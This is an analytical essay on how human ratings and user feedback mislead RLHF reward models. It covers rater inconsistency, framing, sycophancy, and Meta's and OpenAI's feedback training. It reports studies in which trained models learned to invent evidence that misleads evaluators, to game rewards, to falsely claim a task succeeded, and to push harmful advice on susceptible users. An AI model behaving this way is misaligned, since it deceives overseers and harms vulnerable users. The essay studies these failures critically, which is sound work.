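### Whether inconsistent raters change the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable ratings don't cancel out, which would make them matter more. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points lower than the other half's. The correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65.

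But inconsistency means something different here. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated

how much a person's scores vary within a theme ÷ how much they vary across random sets of prompts the same size

A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores for a theme are as scattered as their scores for randomly chosen prompts, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or missing preferences. Calculating the ratio doesn't require anyone to rate the same thing twice.

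This measure can penalise careful raters. Suppose two people each give a 5 to the harmless prompts that make up half of what they rate. On five prompts about computer crime, ranging from mild to severe, a strict rater gives 90, 92, 95, 95 and 98. A more discriminating rater gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The strict rater's ratio is close to 0, and the discriminating rater's is about 0.9. Yet both might give the same scores again tomorrow, and the discriminating rater has told the developer more about which prompts are worse. The discriminating rater also has the lower average, so some of the link between inconsistency and leniency may come from how the researchers measured inconsistency.

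Filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3%, although the paper reports 18.6%. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The reported figure seems to be the sum of these, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%, but a developer who filters out inconsistent raters applies only the first filter.

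Flips are also easier to produce in PluriHarms than in ordinary data. Li and colleagues filled the dataset with borderline cases, aiming for 64% of the prompts to come from the middle three of their eleven harm levels. If many prompts have average scores near 50, removing either the harsher or the more lenient raters will push some of them across the line.

Flipping a verdict doesn't necessarily correct it. A rater who gives every prompt a harm rating of 100 is perfectly consistent, but a chatbot trained on those ratings would refuse harmless requests. The stricter raters in PluriHarms may have firmer values, or they may judge a prompt by its topic and ignore what it asks for. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering or reweighting by consistency would improve a reward model. Until someone tests this, their results support measuring consistency more than they support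 discarding inconsistent labels.

### Inattention and noise

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that some raters weren't paying attention. They say the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and that they vary with wording and content. They also couldn't use demographics, politics or personality to predict who would be inconsistent, and they found no separate cluster of bad raters.

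This shows that a few careless people didn't cause the whole problem. But someone can read a question about suicide carefully and then rate "Hello" without looking at it. A person with no opinion about greetings has little reason to pay attention to them, so in cases like this it is hard, even in principle, to tell inattention from having no opinion.

A more technical objection is that better statistics can handle the inconsistency. Developers could extend the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns choices into scores, to estimate each rater's reliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but reply that a response containing no information should be treated differently from one that depends on the wording, and that ordinary noise models aren't built for errors that lean in one direction.

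The objection seems stronger for non-attitudes than they allow. Suppose 60% of raters want answer A and pick it 90% of the time, while the other 40% have no view and flip a coin. A then gets 74% of the choices. The reward model still scores A higher, but by too small a margin: 1.05, instead of 2.20 without the coin-flippers. A model that estimates raters' reliability could learn to discount the coin-flippers and recover much of the difference.

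Suppose the 40% all pick B because its wording is more soothing. A's share falls to 54%, and the gap nearly disappears, falling to 0.16. This is a shared bias, like the pull of the word "survive" in the operation case, so more labels of the same kind won't remove it. The developer would have to show some raters the same answers with different wording. In such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues are right that developers need a different experiment, not just a more complex noise model.

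### When raters don't notice a swapped choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) approaches the same question through choice blindness, a phenomenon psychologists first demonstrated with photographs. People chose the more attractive of two faces, then the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs and asked them why they had picked the one they were now holding. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and they confidently explained choices they hadn't made.

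Wu tried this with AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from an existing Anthropic preference dataset. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected answer and asked them to justify it. On four of the 20 pairs, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

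One participant had chosen an answer explaining how Lucifer became associated with the planet Venus. The next page showed the answer the participant had rejected, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

The experiment is good evidence that raters won't catch an error that reverses their labels, at least with an interface like this one. Wu separately trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels to see how much damage such errors would do. The experiment with raters also suggests that developers may learn less than they hope from asking for reasons. In 42 of the 200 cases, participants justified a choice they hadn't made by citing details from the answer they had turned down, so some of their reasons for real choices may be made up too.

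The original choices were not necessarily arbitrary. Someone may have a good reason for ordering one of two similar red wines and still not notice when the waiter pours the other. In Wu's experiment, participants no longer saw the two answers side by side, so to spot the swap they had to remember which unfamiliar text they had chosen. Some texts may have been easy to confuse, because the selection rule allowed pairs that differed in just over a tenth of their characters. Participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many of the pairs were close calls.

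Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Paid workers might reasonably assume that the website had made a mistake and carry on. Wu argues that this makes no difference to a developer who records only the label. That's true if the worry is uncorrected errors, but not if the experiment is supposed to show that people lacked preferences.

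Of the written justifications, 18 were objections, 42 fitted the swapped answer, 71 were too vague to classify, and 69 fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. Among the justifications that fitted one answer or the other, 62% matched the original choice, so participants had evidently retained something of it. Language models did most of this classification, though, and Wu says that human validation would strengthen it.

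Earlier experiments give a better reason to doubt that preferences are settled. According to Wu, people whose choice of face was switched carried the false preference into later choices, and people whose political answers were secretly reversed shifted their voting intentions. If believing that you chose something can make you prefer it, your preference probably wasn't very firm. But nobody in Wu's experiment chose between the same two answers again, so we can't tell whether their preferences changed too.

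Wu leaves a retest like the one in Converse's surveys to future work. Researchers would show people the same pairs a few weeks later, with the sides switched, and count how often they made the same choice. If they did so 90% of the time, Wu's participants probably had real preferences and a poor memory for text, but if they did so only half the time, their labels were close to random. Participants left 91% of the swaps unchallenged, which is compatible with either result.

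## Preferences shaped by misleading presentation

The retest that Wu proposes would catch raters who choose at random, but it would miss a rater who picks the same answer every time because its wording misleads them. A developer therefore also needs to know whether the rater would still pick that answer if its presentation did not mislead them.

The table lists five kinds of presentation, ordered roughly by how much each can mislead a reader. The examples adapt the operation case.

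| Presentation | Example | What choosing that answer may still show |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent wording | "90 of 100 survive" in place of "10 of 100 die" | Which answer the rater wants, if they would choose it under either wording |
| Selective emphasis | Recommending the operation without mentioning the alternatives | Which answer the rater wants, given only what they know |
| Confident tone | "This is clearly the right choice for you" | That the rater likes firm advice, or mistook firmness for knowledge |
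| Flattery | "You've thought about this more carefully than most patients" | That the rater enjoyed the compliment |
| False statement | "99 of 100 survive", when the true figure is 90 | What the rater would want if the statement were true |

Answers A and B give the same correct figure in different but equivalent words. They also differ in selective emphasis, since A leaves out the alternatives. The tone of A's recommendation may also be too confident, because the chatbot knows nothing about the patient. Neither answer uses flattery.

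### Where a choice stops being evidence

A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused only by how the options are described. In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose to save the 200. A second group read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would certainly die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 50 in every 100 people would have chosen differently under the other wording.

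Tversky and Kahneman hold that a rational preference shouldn't reverse when only the frame changes. A developer can't resolve the reversal by correcting a mistaken belief, at least if readers understood that saving 200 meant losing 400. A developer who collected labels under only one wording would see a clear majority and not know that the other wording reverses it.

The result doesn't apply directly to RLHF. In the disease problem, each group saw both options in the same frame, and the frame differed between groups. A rater in the operation case sees "90 survive" and "10 die" side by side. This might weaken the effect, since the rater can notice that the two figures agree, or strengthen it, since only one answer uses the pleasanter word.

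When a presentation is slanted, a label's strength as evidence depends on how much the slant sways people who want the other answer. The earlier raters picked A 90% of the time if they wanted A and 20% of the time if they wanted B, a ratio of 4.5. Suppose more soothing wording in A raises those figures to 96% and 60%. The ratio falls to 1.6, so a click on A is only weak evidence that the rater wanted A. A click on B becomes slightly stronger evidence than before, because the rater chose B despite the wording. That click was 8 times as likely from someone who wanted B as from someone who wanted A, and it is now 10 times as likely.

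No kind of presentation automatically makes a choice worthless as evidence, and even a choice based on a false statement can reveal a lot. For example, a patient might pick an answer because it says that 99 of 100 patients survive, when the risk of death is actually ten times higher. Her choice would show fairly clearly that she would accept a 1% risk of death, but not that she wants this answer, since she might reject it if she knew the true risk. Training on her choice would raise the reward model's score for the answer with the false figure, and the model has no separate record of her attitude to risk.

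A reasonable test is whether the rater would make the same choice after seeing whatever the presentation hid or distorted. The developer can check this by correcting a false figure, restoring the missing alternatives, or showing the same fact in both wordings. The label is evidence that the person wants that answer only if the choice stays the same, whichever row of the table the answer belongs to.

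Training on human labels can go wrong in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. A rater may be misled about the facts, and more time, better tools or more expertise should help. A rater may have the facts right but like something they wouldn't endorse on reflection, such as a compliment, and fact-checking won't help. Or the rater may choose well, for a good reason, but the reward model may learn to reward the wrong feature of the answer. In that case the label is sound, and the developer needs different comparisons.

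### Errors that raters miss

People tend to trust confident speakers, and raters seem to trust confident text in the same way. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions that changed their tone. Some told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and others to sound cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in the texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves.

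The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than answers in the normal tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that caution made the models less accurate.

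Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their checks are not a perfect standard, but inattention is a poor explanation for the gap. In an earlier part of the study, they sometimes included an answer to a different question, and raters scored it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. Raters also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, even though a true statement is still true when it answers the wrong question. They had apparently formed a low opinion of the whole answer and let it affect their judgment of each part.

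Overall quality scores have the same weakness. When a separate group rated answers from 1 to 5 by their own criteria, factual errors lowered the score much less than a refusal to answer did. Assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether assertiveness made answers seem better or quality made them seem more assertive.

Training a model against such judgments can make its mistakes harder to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared language models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a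 program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task, and what the reward was based on | Rise in human approval | How often people judged wrongly | How often people accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
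| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | Up 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. When the reward was based on similar arguments, people judged the trained model's answers wrongly 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Without being asked to, the trained models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, to argue consistently for a false conclusion, and to write programs that contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for but still failed on harder cases.

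The time limits matter a good deal because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around fifteen minutes to read. In three minutes, raters could only search for relevant lines. The models were also small by today's standards. In the programming task, no human labels went into training. Instead, the team rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, chosen to imitate the checks that students made in a pilot study. That part of the experiment shows what happens when training exploits a weak check, of which a hurried rater is one example.

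These are clear cases of raters who were misled about the facts. The evaluators wanted the correct answer and stood to earn more by finding it, so when they approved a wrong one they failed by their own standard. Comparing their answers wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because a persuasive mistake can fool most of them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the related point that if the same working conditions affect many raters, they may all lean the same way, and checks based on agreement won't remove the bias.

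### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy or those people's interests. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted human reply on Reddit said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and regretted that the park had no bins. The model later drew public complaints for flattering users.

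Human raters somewhat favor answers that match the user's beliefs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They estimated how well each feature predicted which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

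The same team wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. For each prompt, they paired a truthful answer that explained the mistake with a persuasive one that agreed with the user. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, generally preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They weren't the users who held the misconception, so the persuasive answer didn't flatter them. When they chose it, they had probably been misled about the facts.

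Testing whether people enjoy flattery aimed at themselves requires raters with a personal stake. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which took the person's side for half of them. Another 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In both experiments, people rated the supportive replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the system again. They described the flattering chatbot as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one.

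The published version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants. Across all three experiments, people who received support felt 25% to 62% more in the right and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict. Whether people were told that a reply came from a human or an AI made no significant difference to either effect.

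The live experiment is weaker evidence than it looks that people like flattery. The researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so participants may have rated it lower because it scolded them. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were presumably in the right, and the supportive chatbot may have given them the better answer. The experiments with imagined disputes avoid this second problem, because a crowd had already judged the behaviour wrong.

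Each participant also saw only one kind of reply. A rater who compares two replies side by side might notice that one is flattering them, so a developer can't infer from a 9% difference in ratings how often flattery would win a comparison. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the flattery, but they didn't ask participants to rate the replies again after learning that the chatbot had been set up to agree with them. If preferences do shift, these ratings are a good example of people being pleased by something they would disown.

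Agreement is often the right response, as when a user says that Paris is the capital of France. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore describes labelling each user claim by its validity, its stakes and how open the question is, so that a grader can tell deserved from undeserved agreement.

### How training enlarges a small bias

A 6-point advantage sounds minor, but training can turn a small advantage into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters pick an answer that agrees over one that corrects it 56% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this produces a reward gap of 0.24. If every agreeing answer has one score and every correcting answer has another, ideal training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

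new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap ÷ β)

Here β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the starting model. With β at 0.1, the odds of agreeing with the false belief rise about elevenfold. A model that agreed 30% of the time would then agree 83% of the time, even though raters were nearly indifferent. A model that agreed 0.1% of the time would rise only to about 1.1%, because this kind of training mostly reweights answers the model already gives.

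A majority for agreement isn't enough to produce the effect, because the size of each preference also matters. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers each beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so dangerous that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the heavy defeats outweigh the narrow wins in the average reward, so agreement scores lower on average than correction, and light training would make the model agree less.

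To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts containing a user's mistake and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common, and picking from more answers increased it further. On the remaining prompts, it made agreement less common. This fits Sharma and colleagues' earlier finding that optimising against Anthropic's reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

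The experiment measured reward models, not people, so it can't show that raters caused the tilt. Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why they might have. Raters may prefer an answer that seems kind to the user, even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the user's mistake and favour the answer that agrees with it. The second explanation implies that sycophancy should be worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, as they did in PRISM, than when they rate answers to someone else's, as InstructGPT's raters mostly did. The researchers present this as a conjecture and haven't tested it.

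### When the rater is right and the reward model is wrong

A label can also mislead a reward model when the rater knows the facts and has good taste, because it records which answer the rater preferred but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied a set of answers in which the better ones tended to contain an irrelevant keyword, "AI". In a survey of human raters, 36.05% of pairs had the keyword only in the preferred answer, and 1.31% had it only in the rejected answer.

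The raters were choosing better answers, and there is no sign that they cared about the keyword. But a reward model trained on comparisons like these learned to favour it. When the researchers gave the model pairs with similar content, it scored the version with the keyword higher 76.9% of the time. The average gap in scores was 0.61, which corresponds to a predicted chance of about 65% that a rater would pick the keyword version.

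The labels for this reward model came from another language model, GPT-4.1, and the researchers used the human survey as a separate check that people's choices followed the same pattern. Using GPT-4.1 let them test its preference about the keyword directly. When answers were otherwise similar, it chose the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. The reward model therefore learned to reward a keyword that GPT-4.1 itself tended to reject. When keyword answers were no better than the others, choosing high-scoring answers didn't make the keyword more common.

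Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and the keyword on purpose, and they leave open whether links this strong arise in ordinary training. Weaker ones surely do, since careful answers are often long and knowledgeable ones often sound confident. The same difficulty affects the analysis of Anthropic's data, because answers that match a user's beliefs may have other appealing qualities that GPT-4's 23 features didn't capture.

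In the operation case, the reward model may likewise give part of the credit to the word "survive", even if every rater picked A for its recommendation. Asking raters to write down their reasons is less reliable than collecting comparisons that separate the two features, because Wu's participants readily justified choices they hadn't made. One such comparison would pair an answer that says "10 of 100 die" and makes a recommendation with an answer that says "90 of 100 survive" and makes none. If raters still pick the answer with the recommendation, the reward model has to credit the recommendation instead of the word "survive".

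## Feedback from people using the system

Developers can show raters pairs of answers designed to separate one feature from another, but users ask their own questions and give feedback only when they feel like it. User feedback does, however, come from people with a stake in the answer. The patient in the operation case has to live with the result, and she knows how ill she feels, how much the decision frightens her and what she wanted from the chatbot, all of which a rater has to guess.

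Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* for training Meta's chatbot partly on users' reactions, because annotators who follow guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this feedback also costs the developer nothing, and that training on it can increase use of the product.

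Few users respond, though. On Meta's chatbot, about one message in a thousand gets a Love reaction, a heart that users add by holding a finger on the message. Suppose users give hearts to 0.15% of the messages that please them and 0.03% of the rest. A heart is then decent evidence that a message pleased the user, because pleasing messages are five times as likely to get one. But 99.85% of the pleasing messages and 99.97% of the others get no heart, so the developer learns practically nothing from a missing heart. The people who send hearts may also have different tastes from the people who never do.

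Users also give feedback before they know how things turn out. A patient may press thumbs-up minutes after reading an answer about her operation, weeks before she has it. That thumbs-up records only her first impression, so it would help to ask her again once she knows how the operation went.

### What else each signal could mean

A thumbs-up can mean that the answer was good, that it agreed with the user or brought good news, or that the user is polite. Sometimes the user would retract it if they knew more. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot failed to book a ticket. The user couldn't see the error, so the chatbot got a better reaction by claiming that the booking had gone through. A missing thumbs-up is ambiguous too, since people rarely give one to a refusal, even a justified one.

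It can also be unclear what a thumbs-up refers to. If the patient gives one after ten messages, she may have liked the last answer, an earlier explanation or the conversation as a whole. Han and colleagues tested part of this problem on an Anthropic dataset of comparisons. They randomly kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. But raters had originally judged each answer against a specific alternative, so the test doesn't cover a thumbs-up meant for something earlier in the conversation.

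Heart reactions on Meta's chatbot have a narrower meaning. They cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Users also often add one as they leave, and messages containing "bye" are twice as likely as average to get one. Han and colleagues' reward model predicted hearts well but was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

People may return to a chatbot because it helped last time, but they may also return out of habit or loneliness, because their employer requires it, or because the last answer didn't work. Han and colleagues chose to train on hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot the following week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. They adjusted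 for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but someone already fond of chatbots would probably send more hearts and come back more often whatever the answers were like.

Conversation length is the hardest signal to interpret. A long conversation may mean that the user is absorbed or that they keep rephrasing a question the chatbot misunderstands, while a short one may mean that the first answer was perfect or useless. Length can also conflict with other signals. Training on hearts roughly halved how often Meta's model ended a message with a follow-up question, presumably because users give hearts when they are leaving. Training on conversation length would probably make these questions more common, even with the same users.

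### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues built a reward model that predicts the chance that a message will get a heart. They combined it with two reward models based on annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

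| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heaviest weighting raised hearts by 28%, and the lighter one by 9.7%. The margin of error for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to about 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user could supply many hearts.

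The models also became more cheerful and quicker to end conversations. One replied to a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, earning reward without doing what the developer wanted.

But the goodbyes explain little of the gain. They became about 2 percentage points more common and receive hearts at twice the usual rate, so they would account for only about 2 points of the 28% increase. Most of the rest probably comes from the warmer tone. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may well have wanted a warmer chatbot. But Han and colleagues trained the model to get more hearts, so the increase isn't independent evidence that users were more satisfied.

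The link between hearts and staying doesn't help much here, because an extra 280 hearts per million messages is a rise of only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the earlier estimate implies that this rise would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues leave training on retention or trust to future work and warn that long-term signals are harder to model.

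### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with user feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The changes included better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

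For example, suppose the primary reward scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, while the thumbs-based reward scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the weights are 0.8 for the primary reward and 0.2 for the thumbs-based reward, the correction wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With the same scores but weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 0.9 to 0.7. OpenAI hasn't said what weights it used.

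Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI chose the users' reactions over the testers' impressions and released the update.

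The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

The trial with users was a weak check because OpenAI judged it by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a reward based on those ratings will produce more flattery, and a trial that counts the same ratings will then show an improvement. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they were at least a separate source of evidence.

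OpenAI's two accounts give slightly different causes. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and overlooked how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second attributes the problem to the combination of changes, and calls this an early assessment. Neither compares the update with the same model trained without the thumbs-based reward, so it is unclear how much of the damage that reward caused.

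OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, take hands-on testing more seriously, and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" and give users more control over the chatbot's personality.

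Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

User feedback may have mattered more to GPT-4o than OpenAI's own accounts suggest. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, cites people involved in the training who said that GPT-4o did so well with users largely because OpenAI had trained it on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of subjects like science and reasoning. This suggests that users' choices weren't rewarding better reasoning,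 but the users weren't necessarily wrong, since they may have valued a pleasant tone that such tests ignore.

### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

Average feedback can also hide what happens to a minority of users. Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, a few of whom approved of harmful advice. Even when only 2% of users did so, the models learned to recognise them and encourage things like drug use, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change.

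Suppose harmful encouragement raises approval from 20% to 90% among the 2% of users who are susceptible to it. Overall approval then rises by 1.4 percentage points, and a trial that reports only the average will show a small improvement.

Recruited raters are harder to exploit like this. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But a user's messages may reveal that the user is lonely, gullible or looking for permission.

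The users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers instructed them to approve of the harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues think it is plausible that a small minority of real users would approve of such answers, which would be enough to produce the result.

### Impulse and considered preference

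Even people who aren't especially vulnerable do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been fine. A company that watches only what people consume can't tell these two cases apart, even if it wants to make its users happy.

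They model a person scrolling through a feed as two selves. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. The thoughtful self also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Suppose that after each item the thoughtful self still wants more with probability q, and the impulsive self takes control with probability p. In the basic model, the average number of items seen is

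items wanted + extra items seen on impulse = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose a wanted item is worth 2 to the thoughtful self, an extra item is worth nothing, and each item takes time that would have been worth 1 elsewhere. The table shows what happens as the content changes.

| Feed | Items wanted | Items seen | Net value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0.5) | 10 | 11 | 9 |
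| More worthwhile (q = 0.95, p = 0.5) | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| More compulsive (q = 0.9, p = 0.9) | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| More compulsive still (q = 0.9, p = 0.95) | 10 | 29 | −9 |

Making the feed more worthwhile and making it more compulsive both nearly double the length of a session, but the first change makes the person much better off and the second much worse off. With the most compulsive feed, the thoughtful self expects a visit to do more harm than good, so it stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why a platform's heaviest users sometimes quit abruptly.

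Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports OpenAI's preference for return visits over time spent, because in it the thoughtful self decides whether to visit. But they built it for feeds, and a chatbot user has to type something at every turn, which leaves more room for thought than scrolling does. They also assume that the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's real ones. Usage data couldn't establish that, because it only records what the person did.

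### What people engage with and what they say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares people's use of Twitter with their stated preferences. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users let the researchers collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten latest from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting engagement, such as whether the person would reply or linger for two minutes. Participants then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

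Overall, participants liked the engagement-based algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets, and found the people who wrote them much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so the extra time was a poor guide to what they wanted to read about politics.

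Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It reduced hostility toward the reader's own side and left hostility toward the other side about the same. The researchers chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the algorithm. People might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if more had been available.

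### Liking a chatbot and wanting more of it

Return visits seem to be better evidence than time spent if people come back to what they like. Psychologists distinguish liking something (getting pleasure from it) from wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a person can keep wanting something, and so keep returning to it, while enjoying it less and less.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with chatbots. The researchers made five versions of a language model, ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to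 one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people found the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging than before. But the friendly versions left people an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. They had no discernible effect on people's emotional or social health.

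Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will approve of this friendliness later. The trial also weakens the case for counting return visits as evidence of preference, because a person who misses the chatbot more while enjoying it less might well keep coming back. The trial couldn't measure how often that happens, because the researchers scheduled the visits.

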